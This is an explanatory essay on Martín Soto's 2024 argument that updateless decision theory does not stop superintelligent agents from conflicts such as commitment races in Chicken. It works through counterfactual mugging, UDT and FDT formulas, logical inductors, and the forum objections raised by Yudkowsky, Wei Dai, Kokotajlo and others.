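# Martín Soto's "Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems"

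## What is updatelessness, and why was it expected to prevent conflict?

Updatelessness is an idea in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Most textbook agents are updateful, meaning that when they learn something, they revise their probabilities and pick the act that looks best under the revised ones. An updateless agent instead follows the policy, or complete plan, that had the highest expected value under its prior (the probabilities it held before the information came in), whatever it learns later. Some people who think about advanced AI have hoped that this would keep superintelligences from fighting one another. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argued that it probably would not.

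The post appeared on 8 February 2024 on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI, and on its more technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Soto had been working on updatelessness with the decision theorist Abram Demski. In conversations about conflict between powerful AIs, and about acausal trade (deals between agents who never communicate and only reason about each other), Soto had heard the motto "X will/won't be a problem because superintelligences will just be ...". Soto doubts that a fully satisfactory version of updatelessness exists, that superintelligences would adopt one automatically, and that bargaining between them would go much better if they did. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added the post to the site's curated list, finding a few of its characterisations of updatelessness a bit off but thinking that a huge part of the value of the future may depend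 on how much better agents get at coordinating as they get smarter.

### Counterfactual mugging

The usual way into the subject is a bet that Vladimir Nesov described in March 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On one result, the losing branch, the predictor asks you for $100. On the other, the winning branch, the predictor works out what you would have done had you lost, and gives you a reward only if you would have paid. Nesov set the reward at $10,000. Soto makes it $1,000, so before the toss a policy of paying is worth

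0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Once the coin has landed and you have lost, handing over $100 gains you nothing, because the winning branch did not happen. An updateful agent drops that branch from the sum, compares −$100 with $0, and refuses. Yet before the toss, the same agent would have signed a binding contract to pay if it lost. Soto likens this to a change of goals, since the agent first cares about what happens in both branches and later about only one. An updateless agent keeps both branches in the sum, with their original weights, and pays without a contract.

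Soto remarks that the predictor only has to do better than chance, though how much better depends on the stakes. If the predictor is right with probability q about both payers and refusers, paying is worth 500q − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 500(1 − q) dollars, since a refuser sometimes gets the reward by mistake. At Soto's stakes, paying is worth more when q is above 0.55.

Soto says that the two best-known decision theories both lead an agent to want to sign the contract, but to refuse to pay without it. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT) judges it by what it would be evidence for. The timing matters more for CDT than Soto's summary suggests. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, a CDT agent will sign only if the offer comes before the predictor has scanned it. After the scan, the agent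 can't change the predictor's copy of it, so it refuses to sign even if the coin hasn't landed. An EDT agent will sign at any point until it learns the result. Either agent might also pay in the losing branch if it took seriously the possibility that it was the copy in the predictor's simulation.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai turned the intuition into a decision procedure in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, though the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came later. Dai models the agent as a program that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. The world consists of other programs, some of which call the agent's program. The agent chooses by considering what would happen, across all the programs it cares about, if it returned each possible output for that input. In the mugging, one part of the world program deducts money if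 the agent returns "pay", and another adds money if the predictor's model of the agent returns "pay". The agent weighs both and never sets the probability of the winning branch to zero.

An updateless agent can still learn. Dai's second example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left: 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red draw, and so on. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same answers. The updateless agent gives them because it follows the policy it chose at the start, which specifies an answer for each sequence of draws.

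The theory comes in two versions, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give compact formulas for both. In slightly simplified notation, let o be an observation, a an act available after it, u the agent's utility, and E an expected value under the prior. Let D be the agent's own policy, which it has yet to work out. UDT 1.0 is then

D(o) = the act a that maximises E(u | D(o) = a).

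The formula for EDT differs only in also conditioning on the observation o itself. Without that condition, an agent that has lost the toss once again evaluates "I pay when asked" over both outcomes of the toss, which gives $450 as before.

UDT 1.0 has a flaw, which Dai noticed and Demski and colleagues illustrate with two buttons. You ask an agent to press red or green, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask again. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and otherwise nothing. Pressing green twice is best. But "first round" and "second round" are different observations, and UDT 1.0 chooses an action for each one separately, with only a guess about what it does in the other round. If the agent's prior gives probability r to its pressing red in the other round, whatever it does in this one, then red is worth 5r dollars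 and green 10(1 − r). It therefore presses red whenever r is above two thirds. It can do this in both rounds and get $5 instead of $10.

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy in one go:

D = the policy π that maximises E(u | D = π).

The button game has four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent chooses the one worth $10. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, explains that the agent finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs before it consults any input, and then only has to look up the output for the input it receives.

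Functional decision theory (FDT) belongs to the same family. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If an accurate predictor has computed the same function, your choice and the prediction will match. This is very close to Dai's theory, but a UDT agent conditions on its choice as it would on evidence, while an FDT agent supposes that the function had returned something else and traces the effects through a kind of causal diagram. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), objected that this means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and that Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for computing probabilities under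 such a supposition. The formula in the 2017 paper also selects one output at a time, as UDT 1.0 does. These differences matter little for Soto's purposes, since an FDT agent also needs a prior.

### Dynamic stability

Soto calls the trouble with CDT and EDT in the mugging "dynamic instability", meaning that earlier and later versions of the agent work against each other. Sylvester Kollin, a doctoral student at Stockholm University, objected in the comments that this did not match how philosophers talk. The standard philosophical account of choice over time is "sophisticated" choice, in which an agent plans around what it expects itself to do later. A sophisticated agent facing the mugging foresees that it would refuse to pay after losing, so it never plans to pay. Because it sticks to its plan when it refuses, it is dynamically consistent in the usual sense, but it still forgoes the $450.

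Wei Dai replied that an agent can always follow its plans and still wish it were a different kind of agent. Before hearing how the coin fell, the sophisticated chooser would rewrite itself, if it could, into an agent that pays. Dai called the property it lacks "self-endorsement". Kollin pointed to an academic literature on a similar property, "self-recommendation", and added that it is unclear whether sophisticated choice has it. Soto then explained that the post had called a decision theory dynamically stable if an agent using it always acts just as it would if it could also bind itself to a policy in advance. The LessWrong wiki has a similar definition, so Soto was following the site's usage.

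Kollin still objected that, on this definition, the charge of instability begged the question. Someone who defends sophisticated choice can agree that the agent would like a contract but deny that this shows the agent is irrational. The objection is fair, and Soto's definition does not answer it. But the argument about conflict does not depend on answering it, because agents who would gain from binding themselves have a motive to look for ways to do so, whether or not that motive reflects badly on their decision theory.

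Demski and colleagues prove a formal version of the claim that UDT agents lack this motive. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that a policy's payoff depends only on outward behaviour and not on how the agent arrived at it. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting, and so has the same expected utility. A UDT 1.1 agent has already picked the best policy, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. For UDT 1.0 they need a further assumption, to rule out traps like the one with the buttons. They find even the UDT 1.1 result unsatisfying, because the agent fixes all its future acts in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self whose reasoning it has not already done. The result also concerns expected utility under the agent's own prior, which may be a bad one.

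### Chicken and the commitment race

In the mugging only one party has a choice to make. Conflict needs at least two, and the standard small model of it is Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either dares (drives straight on) or swerves. The first number in each cell is your payoff:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **You dare** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

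You do better to dare if the other driver is going to swerve, and to swerve if the other driver is going to dare. So you benefit from committing, visibly and irrevocably, not to swerve, for instance by throwing your steering wheel out of the window while the other driver still has one.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) generalised from this to agents that choose purely by expected consequences and attach no weight to how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, since they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, since they give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do, so each agent wants to commit as soon as possible, and may do it before having thought enough. Who counts as first depends on what the agents know rather than on clock time, because each yields to whatever commitments it has learned of by the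 time it chooses. Two agents can therefore each commit in ignorance of the other, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

Kokotajlo also describes a case in which both parties mean well. Two AIs think briefly about game theory and rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are formal rules for a fair split. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The two rules can produce different splits, and when the AIs meet years later, they find themselves locked into a war.

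Kokotajlo's post presents updatelessness as part of the danger. Agents of this kind have strong incentives to become updateless early, and doing so "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

Even so, there were decent reasons to expect updatelessness to prevent conflict. Much of the conflict in these models starts because one side expects the other to back down. In the wiki's example, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob steals something small. Retaliating now would only leave Alice worse off, so by standard game theory she lets it go, and a Bob who foresees this has no reason to hold back. An updateless Alice retaliates, provided that people rarely steal from someone like her, so Bob leaves her alone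 and she rarely has to retaliate. Blackmail works in much the same way. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse to pay a blackmailer $1 when refusing means ruin, but grants that agents known to follow FDT would face less blackmail. Schwarz adds that an ordinary but vengeful agent would get the same protection.

The same reasoning applies to Chicken, where throwing out the steering wheel works only on an opponent who will see it and swerve. If your policy is to dare against anyone who tries it, and the other driver knows this, they will keep the wheel, because throwing it out would get them −10 instead of 3. You gain nothing from the trick either, because an updateless agent already acts as it would have wished to commit to acting. If both drivers are like this, neither seems to have any reason to hurry, and they can both swerve for 2 each.

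## Why must an updateless agent still choose what to commit to, and when?

Two updateless drivers will both swerve only if their policies happen to be compatible, and each has to choose a policy before knowing the other's. Updatelessness doesn't determine when an agent should stop thinking and settle on a policy, or which later discoveries the policy should respond to. Soto argues that the agent can answer these questions only from its prior, which may be a poor guide.

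### A mugging on a digit of pi

Soto begins by replacing the coin in the counterfactual mugging with a fact of mathematics. You lose if the trillionth digit of pi is odd and win if it is even. You don't know the digit, and the predictor hasn't picked it to trap you. Soto suggests it might have asked you for a random number before explaining the game. Odd and even look equally likely, so at Soto's stakes a policy of paying again has an expected value of $450.

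This time, though, you could find out which branch you are in by calculating the digit. If you do, and the digit is odd, you will see no point in paying, and a predictor that foresees this would have given you nothing had the digit been even. So if you expect to play this game, you have a reason not to let the payment depend on the digit. You can still calculate it, as Soto agreed when Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. This protects what Soto calls "strategicness", the strategic benefit that others can't influence what you do by changing what you know.

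For a real coin, the obvious moment to reason from is just before the toss. The digit of pi was never undecided, so an agent that wants to be updateless about mathematics has to choose how much of it to treat as unknown. Soto points out that the same choice comes up for the hundredth digit, the tenth digit and Fermat's Last Theorem.

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with Demski, questions whether this version of the mugging makes sense. To find out whether you would have paid, the predictor has to work out what you would do in a world where the digit was different, but no such world exists. If you can calculate pi by several methods, the predictor has to falsify all of them, then the mathematics they rest on, and eventually everything. If it falsifies only the methods it recognises, two agents can get different rewards just because they calculate differently. The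 write-up concludes that such problems have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds. This is a good reason not to rely much on the pi example. But Soto's argument needs only that someone else's behaviour depends on how they expect you to respond to what you work out, which Soto thinks is normal when agents bargain.

### The value of information

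Against all this stands a well-known theorem, which says that free information never lowers a lone agent's expected value. I. J. Good gave the standard proof in 1967, though Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931. Suppose you can either choose an act now or make a free observation first and then choose. Let p(e) be the probability of seeing result e, and V(a, e) the expected value of act a given that result. Choosing now is worth

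max over a of Σ p(e) V(a, e),

because a single act has to serve for every result. Looking first is worth

Σ p(e) [max over a of V(a, e)],

because you can pick the best act for each result. Looking first can't be worth less, since you could always ignore what you saw. It is worth more if there is any chance that the result will change your mind. If a television quiz offers $100 for saying whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, a guess is worth $50 and a calculation is worth $100.

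The proof requires you to be certain that you will respond to the evidence by updating in the standard Bayesian way. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that agents who are unsure of this can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye notes that the principle also fails under some nonclassical decision theories, and defends a replacement for "resolute" agents, who stick to their plans. The proof also requires that looking not affect anything your payoff depends on, and this condition matters most here. In the mugging, looking can affect your payoff because the predictor rewards you according to what you would do after looking.

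*Doubts about Updatelessness* has an example that shows where the line falls. There are two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 1, a predictor gives you $2, provided that you would have paid $1 if it had been 0. You may look at the first bit beforehand. Always paying is worth

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50,

while being willing to pay only if the first bit is 1 is worth

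0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

So you should look, provided that the predictor leaves the first bit as it really was when it works out what you would have done. Suppose instead that it imagines you seeing a 0. It will then find that you refuse, and you will never get the $2. You will still sometimes pay the $1, so your policy is worth −$0.125, and you would have done better to pay every time. The usual proof carries over from acts to policies, but only for information that stays the same in the situation the predictor imagines.

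Ordinary games also challenge the theorem. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) notes that in a game that favours whoever moves first, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, gave examples in which information helps all the players, only the one who gets it, or only the one who doesn't, and others in which it leaves both worse off. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, had earlier objected that the classic cases, in which extra information hurts the player who gets it, compare equilibria of two different games. If you embed both situations in one larger game, in which the players lack complete information about each other, a player can't end up worse off when only their own information improves. This suggests that the harm comes from other people knowing that you will have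 the information and adjusting to it, which is also how the mugging works.

### Whether to commit in Chicken

In Chicken, you can make sure you never crash by watching the other driver and daring only if they swerve. But a driver who knows this is your strategy will dare, and you will have to swerve. Soto says that letting your move depend on theirs gives them power over it. If you had committed to daring whatever they did, they might have swerved instead.

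Soto gives no figures for this choice, but the payoffs in Chicken allow a simple illustration. Let q be the probability, under your prior, that the other driver gives way if you commit to daring. Let waiting be worth 1, on the assumption that the other driver will then dare and you will swerve. Committing is worth

3q − 10(1 − q) = 13q − 10,

which is more than 1 when q is above 11/13, or about 0.85.

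Suppose two drivers both put q at 0.9. Each expects 1.7 from committing, so both commit and both get −10. At q = 0.8, committing is worth only 0.4, so a driver waits. If one driver has q = 0.9 and the other has q = 0.8, the first commits and gets 3, and the second swerves and gets 1. In each case, both drivers do what is best under their own priors, which is all that updatelessness requires. The results also depend on the assumption about waiting. A driver who expected waiting to end with both swerving, for 2 each, would wait even at q = 0.9.

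The figure of 0.9 is wrong if the other driver reasons just as you do, but you have to think about the other driver to discover this, and Soto argues that even thinking about them can hurt you. A rough guess at what they will do, or a moment's thought about the incentives, tells you something about their strategy. If you conclude that they will dare, you will want to swerve, and they may have predicted that. So it is tempting to commit first and think later. Accurate beliefs would not rule out crashes either. If every driver dares one time in twelve and everyone knows it, daring and swerving have the same expected value, and both drivers still dare in one meeting out of 144.

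Demski described this temptation in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), which Soto quotes. A UDT agent wants the option of moving first in every game, so that everyone else has to react to the rules it sets. This works well against an updateful opponent. But two UDT agents will each try to settle on a policy before the other does, while also trying to understand how the other will respond. Demski called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision." The decision is also harder than usual, because a policy is more complicated than a single act and there is less time to think about it.

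Demski also explains why the method that works well within one agent breaks down between two. The versions of you in the winning and losing branches can cooperate because they share a prior, but two separate agents aren't guaranteed to share one. In practice, people's beliefs mostly agree because people have spent a long time learning about the same world, so an agent that sets its learning aside loses its main reason to expect agreement.

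### Learning everything and choosing what to use

Soto argues that you can't escape the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. Knowing a fact doesn't force you to act on it, but you need some procedure for choosing which ones to use, and the same problem arises there. If the procedure's result depends on the facts, your behaviour still varies with what you have learned, and others can exploit that. Otherwise, you settled the matter in advance, from your prior, which is just being updateless.

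Suppose that in Chicken you find out whether the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel before you decide whether to let that affect your choice. If your rule is to swerve whenever a crash is otherwise certain, the other driver can make you swerve by throwing out the wheel. A rule of always ignoring the missing wheel is itself a commitment, and a good one only if few drivers throw out their wheels regardless of what you do.

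The argument is sound, but it shows only that no rule works under every prior. An agent can safely let its choices depend on many facts, because nobody gains by exploiting the dependence, and it may have good evidence about which facts these are. Soto accepts this and thinks superintelligences might find reliable signs of which discoveries are safe.

In a footnote, Soto describes how you could have both benefits. If you know that the trillionth digit of pi will be useful to you only in the television quiz, you can commit to calculating it there, using it, and forgetting it at once, which keeps the strategic benefit everywhere else. Or if you know that ignorance will be strategically useful only in one particular mugging, you can commit to paying in that mugging and use the digit freely everywhere else. Someone who foresaw both would earn the full $100 in the quiz and still have a policy worth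 $450 in the mugging. But according to Soto, agents rarely know which situations they will face, how a given fact would help in them, or even which facts there are to learn.

### The lattice of partial updatelessness

Complete updatelessness and complete updatefulness are therefore the two ends of a large range of options. Two days after the main post, Soto mapped the range in *The lattice of partial updatelessness*. Under Soto's definitions, you update on a fact if some of your decisions would have changed had the fact been different, and a commitment is a set of facts you refuse to update on.

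With three facts, p, q and r, there are eight possible commitments, each a set of facts the agent refuses to update on. The empty set is complete updatefulness, and the set of all three is complete updatelessness. One commitment is more updateless than another if it includes every fact in the other and at least one more, so refusing to update on p and q is more updateless than refusing to update on p alone. But refusing to update on p is neither more nor less updateless than refusing to update on q. Nine of the 28 pairs of commitments can't be ranked in this ordering, which is called a lattice. An agent therefore can't choose a commitment just by deciding how updateless to be, and with ten facts it has 1,024 commitments to choose from.

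Soto's "complete updatelessness" here is narrower than Dai's theory, because it describes an agent that does the same thing whatever happens, while Dai's agent in the urn example changes its answer after every draw. An updateless agent in Dai's sense can choose any place in the lattice, including complete updatefulness, as long as it uses its prior to make the choice.

Real agents are worse off than the diagram implies, since they don't have a list of all the facts they might learn. Soto suggests that they would have to commit to a program that accepts some facts and rejects others. A crude program could reject anything that contains the word "dare", which would be easy to predict but often wrong. A more sophisticated program could run a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each new fact, but its decisions would be hard to predict, and some facts may cause harm as soon as the copy notices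 them. The agent also learns things by studying what the program would do, so it has to decide how much to study.

### Logical inductors and the free parameter

Researchers had run into the same difficulty some years earlier, when they tried to extend UDT to mathematics. Their main tool was the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Simple programs trade on the statements, as in a betting market, and the prices serve as the probabilities. For example, if the distant digits of pi are too hard to predict, the inductor gives any one of them about a 10% chance of being a 7. In *Universal Inductors*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed using logical induction to build a version of UDT that is updateless about logic.

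Garrabrant explained in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) why this is hard. In the usual toy models of updatelessness, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observation, so it can work out a complete policy at the beginning that its later selves can follow without thinking. But an agent that is still learning mathematics can't write down in advance a response to every theorem it might one day prove, so it has to hand control to a later self that is more powerful and that it doesn't understand.

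Demski proposed a workaround in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time, uses its rough beliefs to pick a policy, and lets the policy draw on what the inductor comes to believe after a much longer run. In the mugging with a digit of pi, the short run is too weak to calculate the digit, so the agent picks a policy of paying and sticks to it after the long run has found the answer. Someone still has to decide how short the short run should be. If it is too long, the agent already knows the digit and refuses to pay, and if it is too short, the inductor's beliefs may be so bad that the agent picks an absurd policy. Demski called the method "a dirty trick" and complained that it gave no guidance on this choice.

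A few months later, in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski described the aim as being ignorant enough to pay in the logical mugging, but not so ignorant of the problem's structure as to "do some random thing". Logical inductors don't make this easy. Demski's 2019 post notes that essentially nothing guarantees the quality of their beliefs after a short run, and that thinking for longer is itself a kind of updating.

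Soto, Demski and Alex Appel returned to the problem in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 technical report. They built logical inductors into the agent so that it would keep learning mathematics as it acted, and Soto and Demski had some ideas for combining the benefits of learning with the strategic benefits of updatelessness. By Soto's account, the work only made the trade-off look more fundamental. Exactly what to update on remained a free parameter, a setting that the theory doesn't fix. Soto also mentions promising unpublished results by Diffractor, in which updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run. However, these results assume that the world contains little information that is harmful to learn.

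### Why functional decision theory does not help

Soto holds that FDT leaves the agent with the same choice. In Chicken, an FDT agent has to ask how likely the other driver would be to give way if the agent's own decision function returned "commit". This is the probability q again, and FDT takes it as given. If the agent believes at that moment that q is 0.9, it will commit without thinking further, and it can still crash.

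Soto also doubts that there is a correct value of q for a better reasoner to find. Soto argues that such probabilities depend on who is doing the reasoning, whereas Schwarz complained only that FDT lacks a method for computing them. Mathematics determines whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but not whether it would still be true if the second digit of pi were 9, because the digit isn't 9, and anything follows from a contradiction. Someone who had seen a proof connecting the two might say the theorem would be false, and someone who hadn't might say 50%. Agents can test their methods against real theorems and come to agree about those, but they can still disagree about what would follow from a falsehood, because they can never check.

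In one of Soto's examples, Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will lead Bob to cooperate. She predicts from her rules of thumb about programs like Bob's that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob concludes from his own rules of thumb that he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, and because Alice never made the commitment, neither gets evidence that would improve their methods. The same thing could happen every time they meet. Soto leaves open how serious this is for very capable agents, since the gains from cooperating might lead them to reason in similar ways.

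## Do the objections defeat the argument?

### Learning without fear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper on FDT, commented that he did not recognise updatelessness in Soto's description of an agent that is scared to learn. He argued that for an updateless agent, learning just means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. Information could harm such an agent only if someone else went out of their way to punish it for knowing something, and the punisher would end up worse off for doing so.

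Soto agreed, and admitted that the talk of fear had been something of a caricature. The difficulty is deciding which information your actions should depend on, and updateless agents with different priors decide this differently. For example, the two drivers each put the chance that the other will give way at 0.9. Each has already chosen a policy of not giving way, whatever they learn, so they crash even if they study each other the whole way and see the collision coming.

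Another commenter thought that good design should prevent this. An updateless agent can always do what its ignorant self would have done, so information should never hurt it, and it can adopt an updateful policy if that looks best. The commenter therefore thought it should do at least as well as any updateful agent, and found it odd that it could end up with a predictably bad outcome. Soto answered that the outcome isn't predictable from the agent's own prior, since each driver expected 1.7 from committing, the best of the available options.

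Soto accepts that updatelessness is exactly what you need if you only want to maximise expected value under a given prior, but doubts that an agent will have a prior good enough to stick to for ever. A prior can partly allow for its own gaps, and Soto agrees that this helps, "but eventually your prior needs to end." Yudkowsky is right about what updatelessness is, but that doesn't stop the drivers in the game of Chicken from crashing.

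### Making bullying unprofitable

A more practical suggestion was to sometimes refuse to give way to bullies. In Chicken, you would first try to agree on something fair, such as tossing a coin to decide who dares and who swerves. That is worth 2 to each driver on average, the same as both swerving. If you learn that the other driver has committed to daring, you dare just often enough that they would have done better by cooperating.

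If you dare with probability r, the bully gets 3 when you swerve and −10 when you don't, for an average of

3(1 − r) − 10r = 3 − 13r.

This is less than 2 once r is above 1/13, or about 8%. At that point, you expect

1(1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r,

or about 0.15. By swerving every time you would have got 1. So the policy costs you about 0.85 whenever a bully ignores it, and gains you 1 whenever it persuades a would-be bully to cooperate. It is worth having if fewer than 13 in 24 would-be bullies, or about 54%, ignore it.

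Derek Parfit described a similar gamble in 1984, in a passage that a commenter quoted under Kokotajlo's post on commitment races. You share a desert island with someone who always carries out their threats, and who makes you work for them by threatening to blow up the island. You free yourself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day they forget that you have changed, and threaten to blow up the island unless you give them a coconut. You refuse, and you both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a person who ignores threats, but not rational to ignore that one. An updateless agent would think it rational to ignore that threat too, and would also die.

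Yudkowsky defended the same idea under Kokotajlo's post, using a version of the Ultimatum game in which two players get nothing unless they agree on how to divide $10. If you think $5 is fair and the other player insists on $6, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. They then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more, however early they commit to it. Small disagreements rarely prevent a deal under this rule, since someone who demands $5.10 will be refused only about one time in fifty. This is a good answer to Kokotajlo's story of two AIs that go to war because they use different formulas for a fair split. If the formulas gave similar results, AIs that followed Yudkowsky's rule would usually reach a deal.

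Soto replied that the other player can do the same to you. They can check what you count as fair and punish you more the further it is from their own standard. If you respond to incentives, this gives you a reason to adopt their standard, just as your rule was meant to give them a reason to adopt yours. Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. He said smart agents would act so that nobody gained by trying, and an opponent stupid enough to try anyway would lose out because you wouldn't budge. Soto answered that whoever refused the last dollar on offer would lose out too. And the principle that nobody should gain by being more sophisticated is itself an idea of fairness, which other agents may not share.

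Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what to do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai suggested that everyone might just try to win the races as cleverly as they can, or that there might be a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem and that he knew of no solution. His earlier comments had only described properties that a solution should have.

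Kokotajlo proposed an agent that maximises expected value but won't do anything that a built-in test classifies as being exploited. Anthony DiGiovanni doubted that this could work reliably. The would-be exploiter may have reasoned in the same way, concluded that compromising would weaken its bargaining position, and bound itself never to compromise. The agent's refusal then comes too late to change what the exploiter does. Kokotajlo replied that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, any more than they can exploit a rock, though the agent can still suffer whatever the other side threatened. DiGiovanni agreed, and added that the other side doesn't have to be stupid to carry out its threat, since its commitment may have looked like a good bet when it was made.

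Both thought that some asymmetries favoured fair agents. DiGiovanni suspected that only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would want to bind itself to carry out such threats. But neither thought this solved the problem. Punishing bullies is probably a sensible policy in many worlds, but whether it is sensible in yours depends on how many bullies will ignore it, which you have to estimate from your prior.

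### Updating only on calculations

Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on anything it calculates, but not on anything it observes. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races should have sensible outcomes. It still pays in the ordinary counterfactual mugging. It doesn't pay in the version with the digit of pi once it has calculated the digit, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare. An agent that foresaw one could also bind itself by other means, such as building another agent to act for it.

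Soto first replied that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, a point associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine. The commenter didn't see the difficulty, since you can define an agent with a prior over possible universes, a channel for observations, and internal calculations. Soto was still willing to assume that all superintelligences would draw the line in the same place.

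The second reply was that some agents might refuse to update on their calculations if they thought they could gain by it. Soto would follow the rule if everyone else were certain to, but superintelligences may start with very different priors and make commitments before their beliefs have converged. In Chicken, suppose the other driver commits to daring without thinking about you. You follow the rule, calculate that they will dare, and swerve, so they get 3 and you get 1.

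The commenter would accept losses like this, which are small compared with a crash. They asked for a realistic example of bargaining in which it helps to be updateless about logic, because Soto's account of bargaining seemed to show that being updateless "plausibly leads to terrible and unwanted decisions". Soto was short of time and suggested talking in person, and nobody in the thread gave an example.

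This objection is stronger than the others because Soto doesn't show that the rule would do badly under the priors that superintelligences are likely to have. It still doesn't refute Soto, who claims only that no rule is best under every prior. The rule's main weakness is that it rewards bullies. The more drivers follow it, the more often someone who commits to daring will get 3, and the more tempting it becomes to commit early.

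### Whether a program can move first

One reader couldn't see how updateless agents could race at all. If each agent is a fixed program, its output is already settled and calculating only lets the agent discover it, so it makes no difference which agent finishes first.

Soto agrees that there is a fact about what each program will output, but neither program knows it while it is still running. Neither can find out by fully simulating the other, because the other might be simulating it, and the calculation would never end. So each has to guess, and its guess may include how the other's choice depends on its own. An agent that thinks the two choices are independent has no reason to hurry, but one that thinks settling on daring now will make the other more likely to swerve has a reason to stop thinking and settle. It may even avoid simulating the other agent, in case the other notices and becomes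 aggressive. Moving "first" here means deciding after less thought, so that the other agent's reasoning has to take that decision into account. Soto thinks an agent would need some strange beliefs to commit this way, and worries mainly that an AI might hold them early in its development.

Other commenters tried to remove the advantage of committing. They argued that throwing out your steering wheel doesn't influence a driver who is wearing a blindfold, so if both drivers wear one, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because you bind yourself to act on your prior and hope that the other driver sees this and adjusts.

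Another idea was to defeat predictors by basing your choices on random numbers or obscure details of your past. In the counterfactual mugging, this can't gain you much, because even a perfect cheat, who always gets the reward and never pays, expects $500, while someone who pays expects $450. In Chicken, it also hurts you, because an unpredictable policy doesn't deter anyone.

Finally, one commenter thought that Soto had blamed the wrong thing. The commenter argued that what people want from decision theory may be achievable only in simple single-player situations, and that games with several players can't be reduced to these. Soto largely agreed, describing the trade-off as a fundamental obstacle in game theory, at least as we currently model it. This does little damage to the argument, since updatelessness can fail to solve a problem it didn't cause. Soto added that practical solutions fitted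 to our actual situation might almost eliminate the problem, but was unsure whether to be that optimistic.

### Whether greater intelligence helps

One objection is that superintelligences will find a way to coordinate, since they will be able to do many things that seem impossible to us. Soto thinks expecting them to succeed is a good rule of thumb for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. But beating a copy of yourself at Go doesn't get easier as you get better, and Soto thinks avoiding wasteful conflict is more like playing against the copy. Smarter agents will find more reliable ways to cooperate, but they will also find cleverer ways to take a larger share. You could still expect the first effect to be larger, but you would need an argument for it.

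The comparison with Go is a little unfair to the optimists, because in Go one player's gain is the other's loss, while two drivers in Chicken both want to avoid a crash. As the drivers get smarter, they may get better at avoiding one. Soto claims only that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee this.

Soto also asks whether competition would favour updateless agents, and compares them with reckless gamblers. Suppose you can bet repeatedly at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. Staking everything each time maximises your expected wealth, but gives you a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten bets. Kelly betting means staking the fraction of your wealth that gives the fastest long-run growth, which here is 20%. Your wealth then typically grows by about 2% per bet, and you don't go broke. An agent that commits to daring is like the gambler who stakes everything, because it does very well if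 its prior is right and very badly if it isn't. Updateful agents don't bet everything on their prior, so they might last longer.

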